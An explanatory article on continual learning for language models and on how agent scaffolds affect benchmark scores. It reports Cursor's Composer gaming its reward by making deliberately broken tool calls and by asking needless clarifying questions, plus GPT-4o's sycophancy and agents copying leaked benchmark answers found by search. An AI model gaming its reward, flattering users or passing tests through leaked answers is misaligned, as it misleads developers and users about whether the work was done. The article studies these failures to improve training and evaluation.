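OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results look good.

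### How Cursor updates Composer every few hours

Cursor's "real-time" reinforcement learning uses a faster version of the same process. Jackson and colleagues describe this cycle:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint of Composer to its users.
2. Software in the code editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
3. The training system turns the responses into rewards.
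4. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the new checkpoint hasn't got significantly worse at anything.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best on-policy, meaning that the training data comes from the current version of the model. Training on data from a month-old checkpoint would correct mistakes that the current model may no longer make. The rewards are noisy because a programmer may delete a good edit for unrelated reasons, so each update needs a very large batch of data.

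Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it finds a programmer much harder to simulate than a computer. Real interactions avoid that difficulty. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, updates from this method had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stayed in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

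All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, so readers can't tell how much of these effects could be due to chance.

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

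### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended. Composer did this in two ways.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A deliberately broken tool call earns 0, which is better, so training made broken calls more common on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is the better choice again.

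The other exploit was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

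Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. They add that the reward has to capture what users want. The GPT-4o update shows why this condition matters, because feedback from real users probably contributed to the model's sycophancy. Programmers can often tell within an hour whether code works, but someone who receives flattering advice may not discover for months that it was bad.

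### A fast series of fixed checkpoints

Composer's weights still don't change while it answers. If a programmer corrects it in the morning, the correction affects its next answer only because it is in the context. The same correction may contribute to a checkpoint that Cursor releases that afternoon, but it will be a tiny part of the training data, and the new checkpoint will reach every user. Someone who works all day may use two or three checkpoints, each fixed and tested before release.

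A new employee who hears once that the firm never emails customers on Fridays can remember it, while Composer's training extracts tendencies that show up across thousands of users. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring the training closer to how an employee learns. It also expects agents to work for longer between messages from the user. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

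### Why new training can damage old skills

Frequent updates risk catastrophic forgetting. A model with only two weights is enough to show how new learning can overwrite old. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The weights start at (1, 0), and the model has already learned its old task, which is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). The new task is to output 1.6 for the input (0.6, 0.8), where the model currently gives 0.6. The error is 1, and gradient descent on the new task alone removes it by moving the weights in the direction of the new input:

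(1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).

The output for the new task is now correct, but the old input gives 1.6 instead of 1. Both inputs use the first weight, and the loss for the new task didn't measure the effect on the old one. Weights of (1, 1.25) would have satisfied both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would have reached them, so the error came from the choice of training data rather than a lack of capacity.

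A model can also forget because it has too few weights for everything it needs to learn, so new knowledge has to overwrite old knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) puts the main emphasis on this cause.

The problem also affects updates that only add recent facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued pretraining several models on newer web text and tested them on questions about dated events. Checkpoints that learned more also forgot more, and the amounts learned and forgotten were often close. This held across models, learning rates and periods of text. Some checkpoints gained more than they lost, so such training can be worthwhile, but developers who report only the new facts a model has learned omit much of the effect.

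### Replay and adapters

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. In the example with two weights, replay would have led to weights of (1, 1.25). *Forget Forgetting* (2025) varied the number of stored examples in tests on images and on eight kinds of language task. For images, accuracy rose gradually as the store grew and then levelled off, so a developer may not need to keep every old example.

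Replay requires the old data. The company that trained a model usually has it, but a firm that adapts an open model often doesn't, because many developers publish the weights without the training data. Replay also adds computing time, and if the old data includes users' conversations, the company has to keep them for longer.

An adapter is a small set of added weights. The developer freezes the original model and trains only the addition. In the common method LoRA, a weight matrix W is replaced in the calculation by

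W + BA,

where A and B are two narrow matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a width of 16, A and B together contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144, or about 0.4% as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the large model and a separate adapter for each customer. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

An adapter can still cause forgetting while it is attached, because BA changes the model's output for old tasks as well as new ones. The link between learning and forgetting in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* also appeared with LoRA adapters of different widths. A narrower adapter usually causes less forgetting but learns less. Training one adapter on several subjects in turn can also overwrite what it learned about the earlier ones.

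The kind of training also matters, but the evidence is mixed. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some researchers found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on sample answers. Another team found severe forgetting when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on one task after another.

### Fast and slow weights

Another approach splits learning between a part of the system that changes quickly and a part that changes slowly. Tiwari and colleagues treat the text in the model's context as "fast weights". Their method keeps rewriting the model's instructions to absorb the details of a task, while reinforcement learning makes smaller changes to the model's actual weights, which are the slow part.

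On reasoning tasks, the combined method needed as little as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone did. The trained models also stayed closer to the original, with up to 70% lower KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' token probabilities differ. When the subject changed during training, the combined method continued to learn each new task, while reinforcement learning alone stalled. These results suggest that some forgetting is avoidable, because ordinary training changes the weights to store details that could have stayed in a prompt.

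### Weights that change during an answer

Test-time training is an exception to the rule that inference leaves the weights unchanged. The system turns the user's input into a small training task, such as predicting some parts of the input from others. It runs a few training steps, then answers with the updated weights. Many versions restore the original weights before the next input, so the changes don't carry over to the user's next conversation.

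Test-time training can help with an unusual problem. Behrouz and colleagues used a model with 1 billion weights to compare several methods on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of inferring a rule from a few examples. Success rose from 0% with examples in the prompt to 10% with test-time training. But the comparison used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable under standard settings.

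A method that resets after each input can't build up experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested one such method, In-place TTT, on six years of company reports. The model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall after each report. Its accuracy stayed between 34.5% and 51.5% and was never clearly different from the untrained model's. Keeping the changes would let learning accumulate, but each user would then need their own changed weights, and forgetting would again be a problem.

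### Google's sleep framework

Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026) describes a method intended to move recent knowledge into longer-lasting weights. It builds on an idea that Behrouz and Mirrokni proposed in *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward networks never change after training. Their design, Hope, has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. One block might update ten times for each update of the next.

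Each update to a fast block can erase what the block has just learned. The model therefore has a "sleep" phase, in which it stops taking in new text and saves that knowledge first. The paper by Behrouz and colleagues divides this phase into two stages. The first, consolidation, works like this:

1. The software calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, much like an adapter, to the next slower block.
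3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the updated fast block gives the same answers as the model did before the update.
4. It applies the update, switches on the new weights and clears the space that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

The old weights in the slower block stay frozen in step 3, which protects what they already store but makes the block grow with each sleep phase. In practice, the developer can build the model with spare weights and switch them on as needed, but a model in use for years could run out.

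The other stage, "dreaming", produces training material. The model writes several texts based on what it has recently read, and the software keeps the most promising ones and a few chosen at random. It trains a temporary copy of the model on each text. If the copy does better on a test, the original model gets a reward for writing that text, so it gradually writes more useful material.

One experiment trained models on short passages, then tested whether they could answer questions about the passages without having them in the context. SEAL, an earlier method in the table, also has a model write its own training texts.

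| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Training on the passages themselves produced almost no improvement. Most of the gain came from training on texts the model wrote about them, which fits the evidence that models learn a fact better when their training data states it in many ways. The sleep method's advantage over SEAL was only 2 to 3 percentage points.

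A translation test measured forgetting more directly. Models learned two languages new to them, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained, while a version of Hope with three levels of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one language.

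On competition mathematics, the method raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 73.8% to 79.2% on one exam but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on another. It beat the alternatives on all three exams tested, by 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points.

These results are promising for a research method, but the models had only about 1 to 8 billion weights, and the tests covered far less material than a year of real use would. Google Research writes that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. As of early December 2026, no major developer had announced a frontier model that updates its own weights while serving the public. Developers use replay and adapters, but usually to prepare a checkpoint that then stays fixed. Cursor comes closest to continual weight updates in a public product, but it still releases separate checkpoints.

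### Comparing weight updates with fixed weights

*Continual-ARC* notes that researchers have compared memory and weight updates "only in pieces". Many tests cover only one of the two. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), for example, tested commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with a full conversation history, a notepad or an external memory system. Its tasks, which include forecasting disease outbreaks and querying databases, contain hidden patterns that a system can discover only by carrying information from one task to the next.

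*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* covers both sides with a benchmark called ImprintBench. It uses recent news, changes to open-source software and the changing preferences of individual users. Suppose a software library renames one of its commands. The benchmark's six abilities would then look roughly like this:

- Acquisition is giving the new name when asked.
- Temporal update is no longer giving the old name as current.
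- Referential resolution is understanding "the command that replaced the old one".
- Multi-hop reasoning is combining the new name with other knowledge, for example to work out which programs will fail.
- Implicit relevance is using the new name in a program when the request doesn't mention the change.
- Boundary awareness is admitting ignorance about changes the system hasn't learned.

The researchers found systematic failures in both retrieval-based and training-based methods. A system can therefore pass a simple quiz on new information and still fail to use it in ordinary work, even if its weights have been updated.

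*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same kind of model, with 8 billion weights, and found that the best method depended on whether the model faced new subjects or facts that changed over time. In the experiment on new subjects, a rewritten prompt gained almost 40% in finance and then lost that gain. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version, did best in that experiment.

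To test drifting facts, the researchers took copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. At each step they gave the methods 500 facts that had changed and also tested facts that had not. Self-distillation now did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pull towards old answers that had protected earlier subjects seems to have interfered with replacing outdated facts, and it damaged correct ones too.

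Prompt rewriting scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning, the best of the weight-updating methods, learned some of the changes without the same loss on unchanged facts.

In the test with company reports, the signal was much weaker, and the ranking of the methods changed again. Reinforcement learning got worse, probably because it reinforced lucky guesses. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, compared with about 50% for the untrained model.

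The tests in a web email app did not show either approach to be better. On chains of three dependent steps, a written playbook raised a larger model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from 0% to 40%. With ten steps, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

None of the eight methods could search a collection of documents, which limits what the test on drifting facts can show. A system that could read the current Wikipedia page would have had the new answer. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, search greatly improved accuracy on changed facts. The low scores on the drifting-facts test show how hard it is to keep facts current in a prompt or in the weights of a small model, which is a good reason to keep such facts in a searchable store.

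### Does learning on the job require weight updates?

A person who starts a new job learns names and rules and gets better at judging which problems matter. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system with fixed weights could do the same.

In a comment on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong essay, its author argues that a larger context can't be enough. On this view, a model reading its context chooses among the ideas that training made available, so more evidence won't help if the right idea isn't among them. A person who spends years in a new field can develop ways of thinking that nobody taught them, and the author believes a model would have to change its weights to do the same.

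The amount of experience an agent accumulates is another reason to update the weights. The coding agent with 50 steps produced a context of about 108,000 tokens. Ten such tasks would fill a 1-million-token context window in a day, and a working year at that rate would produce about 250 million tokens. A store can hold all of that, but the model can read only a small part at once. Training can pick up a weak pattern spread over thousands of cases, none of which would look important enough to retrieve.

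One argument that fixed weights may be enough is that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. A model can define a new concept in its notes, use it in later work and build further concepts on it, much as a programmer can write new functions without changing the programming language. The agents that wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem built on one another's results for days with fixed weights. In one comparison, CASCADE's saved cases did better on most tasks than a method that updated the weights.

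The Fermat project is good evidence that a system with fixed weights can accumulate a large body of work. It is weaker evidence that such a system can develop an experienced worker's judgment, because mathematicians had already found the proof and software could check every step. The essay's claim that a model with fixed weights can't reach some ideas, whatever its context contains, is hard to test because poor notes or poor retrieval could also cause a failure.

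A company could also update an agent's weights periodically, rather than never or constantly. It could collect the agent's experience in a store during the week, train a new checkpoint on it at the weekend and test the checkpoint before Monday. The weights would then capture patterns that are hard to write down, while the store kept recent details. The main difficulty is that training on one organisation's work doesn't yet reliably teach a model how that organisation operates, as Goedecke reports for company code.

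### Choosing where to put new information

For a practical system, the choice depends mainly on how often the information changes, who needs it and whether someone may have to remove it. The bookkeeper's firm could use all five methods:

| Method | How often the information changes | Who needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rarely for a standing rule, or with every task | Everyone on a task, or one user | "Write all amounts in euros" |
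| Retrieval | Often | Everyone with access to the documents | The current table of late fees |
| Memory | As people work | One person or a small team | A colleague's preferred date format |
| Fine-tuning | Rarely | Everyone who does the same job | Sorting invoices into the firm's 200 categories |
| New model | With each release | All users | Better reading of handwritten receipts |

Suppose the firm changes its fees every week, and preparing, training and testing a new checkpoint takes two weeks. The checkpoint would be out of date by the day it was released, but an employee can replace the fee table in a minute. Fine-tuning makes more sense for sorting invoices, because the categories are stable, the firm has thousands of past examples, and the differences between categories may be hard to put into words.

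Cost used to be a stronger argument for fine-tuning, because a model trained in a skill doesn't need a long explanation of it in every prompt. At $8 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.2, including 5,000 tokens of instructions in each of 100,000 monthly calls costs $4,000 a month. If the provider can reuse the instructions from its cache at $0.20 per million tokens, they cost about $100. Few firms would train and maintain their own version of a model to save $100 a month.

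Information that someone may ask the firm to delete should stay out of the weights. If a customer wants their payment history removed, the firm can delete the records and any notes that mention them. But if it has trained an adapter on that history, it also has to discard the adapter and train a new one without that customer's data. A new checkpoint also needs new safety tests, while a corrected fee table usually needs only a check that the figures are right.

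The methods work best together. The firm could fine-tune a model to sort invoices, have it retrieve the current fees, and keep each employee's preferences in memory. When the provider replaces the underlying model, the fee table and the preferences will still be usable. The adapter from fine-tuning won't fit the new model's weights, so the firm should keep its training examples to train another.

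## How scaffolds change test results

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring the results, such as a program that checks whether a bug is gone. A model can't attempt these tasks without a scaffold, so every score measures the model and scaffold together. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as this pair. In the billing example, the agent might have failed with the same weights if the scaffold had left out the "command not found" message. But leaderboards often list results under the model's name alone.

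### A ranking that flips

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks in two scaffolds, with these invented scores:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 65 | 62 | 63.5 |
| Scaffold's average | 62.5 | 66 | 64.25 |

Model B wins by 5 points in scaffold X, and model A wins by 8 in scaffold Y. Moving from X to Y raises A's score by 10 points and lowers B's by 3. The difference between these two changes is the interaction:

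(70 − 60) − (62 − 65) = 13 points.

If the interaction were zero, changing the scaffold would affect both models equally, so their ranking would be the same in either scaffold.

Each score is the sum of the overall average, a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction effect. For model A in scaffold Y, the sum is 64.25 + 0.75 + 1.75 + 3.25 = 70. Each effect's share of the variation among the four scores is proportional to its square, so the models account for about 4%, the scaffolds for 22% and the interaction for 74%. Someone who knew only the models' averages would conclude that A is slightly better and miss that the ranking reverses when the scaffold changes.

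*MedicalHarness* adds a fourth source of variation, the difference between repeated runs of the same pair. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 4 points, the interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 4²) = 8 points. An interaction of 13 points could then easily be due to chance, and the testers would need more tasks or more runs to tell whether it was.

### Specialist scaffolds and a general one

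Some of the largest measured gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models through the same testing software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reported 21,730 runs, costing about $40,000, with nine models on nine benchmarks that covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Earlier work had rarely allowed fair comparisons, because researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

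The HAL team compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with its own general scaffold. The specialist scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where they fix real software bugs. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. Some gaps in scores were large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialist coding scaffold and 34% in the general one, according to HAL results cited by Zhang and colleagues.

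In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed HAL's public results for 18 models. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold to the calculation improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that progress in AI cuts the cost of a given score about tenfold a year, so that saving is equivalent to two years of progress.

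Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and reading files, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% if the models had been reordered at random. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order mostly held.

Gundlach and colleagues caution that these results depend on the baseline. A weaker general scaffold would have made every specialized scaffold look better, and a stronger one would have narrowed the gaps. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, and their designers may have fitted them so closely to it that they would do worse on others.

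*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) found a median gap of 15.6 points across 64 comparisons of the same model in two scaffolds. Most of these comparisons also come from HAL, so this is not independent confirmation. For some of the others, Donahue compared each model's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring systems, which gives a larger gap than a typical choice between two scaffolds would.

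A scaffold built for a benchmark can score lower on it than a general-purpose one. According to Donahue, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, which researchers had built for that benchmark, and 77.8% in Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for general programming. Anthropic can train its models to work in Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues consider this plausible but say they can't show it with their data.

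### Comparing general-purpose scaffolds

The gaps are usually smaller when all the scaffolds are general products. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested seven such scaffolds, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Goose and OpenCode, with ten models on 274 office and software tasks. Each combination of task, model and scaffold ran once. The best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B.

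Qwen's results show how an interaction between model and scaffold can arise. Qwen averaged 52.8 across the seven scaffolds, Goose averaged 62.5 across the ten models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the model and scaffold effects simply added up, Qwen in Goose would have scored 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3, but it scored 25.9. One cause, visible in the run records, is that Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose didn't offer, while other models read the text files with Goose's command line. Qwen made no such invalid calls in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool.

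No scaffold was best for all ten models. Yao and colleagues then tested how much a user would gain by choosing a scaffold separately for each model. They chose the scaffolds using one set of tasks and measured the results on another. The share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over the best single scaffold, while the average score, which includes partly completed work, hardly changed. This comparison reflects the practical benefit more fairly than the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, because few users would knowingly choose the worst.

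*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small differences in success but very large ones in cost. It tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks, 300 runs in total.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved, Qwen | Tasks solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
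| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. The pass rates are weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. Vats and Golev also gave the three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and written advice, which removed one of the usual differences between them.

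The 40-fold difference is probably too large. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that resends the context with each call, while OpenCode's works out to about 26,000. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, Goose used about 19,000 tokens per request and OpenCode about 22,000, and their totals per task differed only 1.3-fold. The two studies used different tasks, models and software versions, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap between 40-fold and 1.3-fold. Vats and Golev took their token counts from the scaffolds, and they list differences in counting among the likely causes of the 40-fold difference.

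With both models, Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, while OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two agents with the same pass rate can therefore need different supervision, because a wrong solution takes longer to notice than an unfinished one.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial scaffolds with those built by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an agent using the model completes about half the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own version of ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and actions. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in its own Triframe scaffold, which proposes several actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the best.

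METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

This seems to conflict with Claude Code's lead of more than 35 points on CORE-Bench Hard with the same model, but the two tests used different tasks and compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. The agents in METR's tests also had nobody to consult, while people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

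### Separating the two effects

Running several models in several scaffolds makes it possible to estimate how much each contributes to the scores. *How good is your harness?* did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes as 89 hard command-line tasks based on real work. The analysis found that choosing the best scaffold helped scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds suited certain models better than others.

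These interactions make it harder to predict the scores missing from most leaderboards. Suppose nobody had run model B in scaffold Y in the invented example. If we just added the effects, we would assume that B gains the same 10 points as A and predict a score of 75. The real score is 62, and the 13-point error is the interaction.

The results also depend on which models and scaffolds a study includes:

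- According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark called Claw-SWE-Bench found that the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.
- Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.
- *Scaffolding myth* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an IBM study in which the model explained 28.2% of the variation and the scaffold 0.6%. The agents worked in unfamiliar settings without memory.

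Zhang and colleagues chose models with very similar leaderboard scores, and one of their scaffolds was deliberately bare, with no retries and no way to shorten the context. Both choices increase the scaffold's share of the variation. A study with one very weak model and several similar scaffolds would tend to find that the model matters more. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared.

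In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each of the three models scored highest with a different scaffold, but the leads were 2.5, 0.5 and 2 points. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about 60%, the standard error of a score is about 5 points. The study is therefore much better evidence that scaffolds change scores than that they change rankings.

### Other reasons why findings differ

Part of a scaffold effect can come from tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points between scaffolds. But the simplest scaffold had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so the test can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the planning steps. A software fault also stopped some runs. When Starace counted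 those runs as wrong answers instead of leaving them out, the gap fell to 14 points.

Starace predicted before running the tests that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The results did not support this, since Opus gained the most of the three Claude models on the harder questions. But in the tests by Yao and colleagues, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. A weak model may fail because it can't adapt to an unfamiliar tool, and a strong one may be better at using a scaffold's extra structure. Which effect matters more probably depends on the tasks.

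Time and token limits can also create score differences that look like differences in ability. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to the Terminus 2 scaffold lowered its score on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could still do the work with Terminus 2 but needed more time. A test with a short limit therefore favours fast scaffolds.

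Many leaderboard positions are meaningless because the samples are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires at least five attempts at each task, but repeating the same 89 tasks doesn't remove the error that comes from which tasks the benchmark contains. If an agent always solves 65% of them and always fails the rest, its score has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 89), or about 5 points, however often it runs. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* compared 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard and found that 24 differed by no more than noise.

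Developers also tune scaffolds to popular benchmarks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) notes that several teams were directly optimising for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its own automatic search produced a scaffold in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4%. Only one scaffold had a higher reported score with that model, 81.8%, and the researchers could not reproduce it from the published code. A score from a scaffold tuned this way shows how well a model can do on the benchmark's tasks with a lot of help, but the model may not do as well on a customer's work.

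### Leaks through search

Benchmark designers often publish their questions and answers so that others can check and reuse them. During the test, an agent with web access can search for the distinctive words in a question, find the benchmark's data file in the results, and copy the answer. The scoring software marks it correct because it checks only the final answer.

If a model's training cutoff precedes a benchmark's publication, the answers won't be in its weights, but search can still put them in its context window.

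Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which agents found the correct answer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, or in a research paper. The researchers used a language model to search the logs for these cases, so they may have missed others. Even a few leaks can distort a comparison. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks by itself and finds leaked answers to another 6 online, it scores 56. The same agent without web access scores 50, and the difference looks like a benefit of better research tools.

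Testers can block the pages that hold the answers, but copies may remain elsewhere. Keeping the answers private is safer. The answers to GAIA's main test set are private, while those to its practice set, which Starace used, are public. Writing new questions also works until someone publishes them. For tasks that don't need current information, testers can turn off web access.

A scaffold can also contain test answers. The official software for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included a scaffold whose prompt contained worked examples, some of which were real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. A memory store causes a similar problem if it isn't emptied between attempts, because notes from the first attempt can reveal the answer during the second.

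### Three questions and the scaffold each one needs

The right choice of scaffold depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Which scaffold to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | The same ones for every model, with equal tools and budgets | The chosen scaffold may suit one model |
| How will a product perform? | The exact version and settings that customers will use | The test tasks may differ from real work |
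| What is the most a model can do? | Several, each tuned to the model, with a generous budget | A better scaffold may still exist |

Testing models in a single shared scaffold gives a clear ranking, but only for that scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds and reporting how often the ranking changes. If model A wins in one scaffold and model B wins in the other, and the differences are larger than the noise, neither model is better in general.

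Someone choosing a product has less reason to care whether the model or the scaffold produced a result. If the bookkeeper's firm plans to use model A in scaffold Y, it should test that pair on its own invoices, with the permissions and spending limits it will have in practice. It should also check what kinds of errors the pair makes because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details online while attempting the task.

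Gundlach and colleagues recommend answering the third question, which matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, by running several scaffolds and taking the best result. This result is a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since someone may later build a better scaffold. But the highest of several scores is partly due to luck, so testers should measure the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

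Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the standard scaffold. A company could therefore report its own model's score in a tuned scaffold beside its rivals' scores in the standard one, and claim a clear lead that came entirely from the scaffold.

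### What a usable result states

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "harness card", a structured description of the scaffold, including its tools, context handling, retries and permissions. The example command in Terminal-Bench's instructions already names the benchmark version (4.1.0), the scaffold, the model and the number of attempts. It doesn't give the scaffold's version, although the Claude Code updates of spring 2026 showed how much that can matter.

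A reader needs at least these eight facts to interpret a result:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the weights behind a model's name without notice. |
| Scaffold version | An update to the prompt or the context handling can change the score. |
| Tools | A model may fail because it lacks a tool, as Qwen did in Goose. |
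| Internet access | Search can supply new facts or leaked answers. |
| Memory state | Saved notes may come from earlier attempts at the same tasks. |
| Budget | Limits on time, tokens or reasoning can stop an agent before it finishes. |
| Attempts | Several tries can count as one success. |
| Date | Websites, models and benchmarks change. |

The number of attempts can change a score more than the scaffold does. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, it has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of solving the task at least once and an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of solving it every time. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual gap would be smaller. A report still has to state whether its score is the average, the best of five or the share of tasks solved every time.

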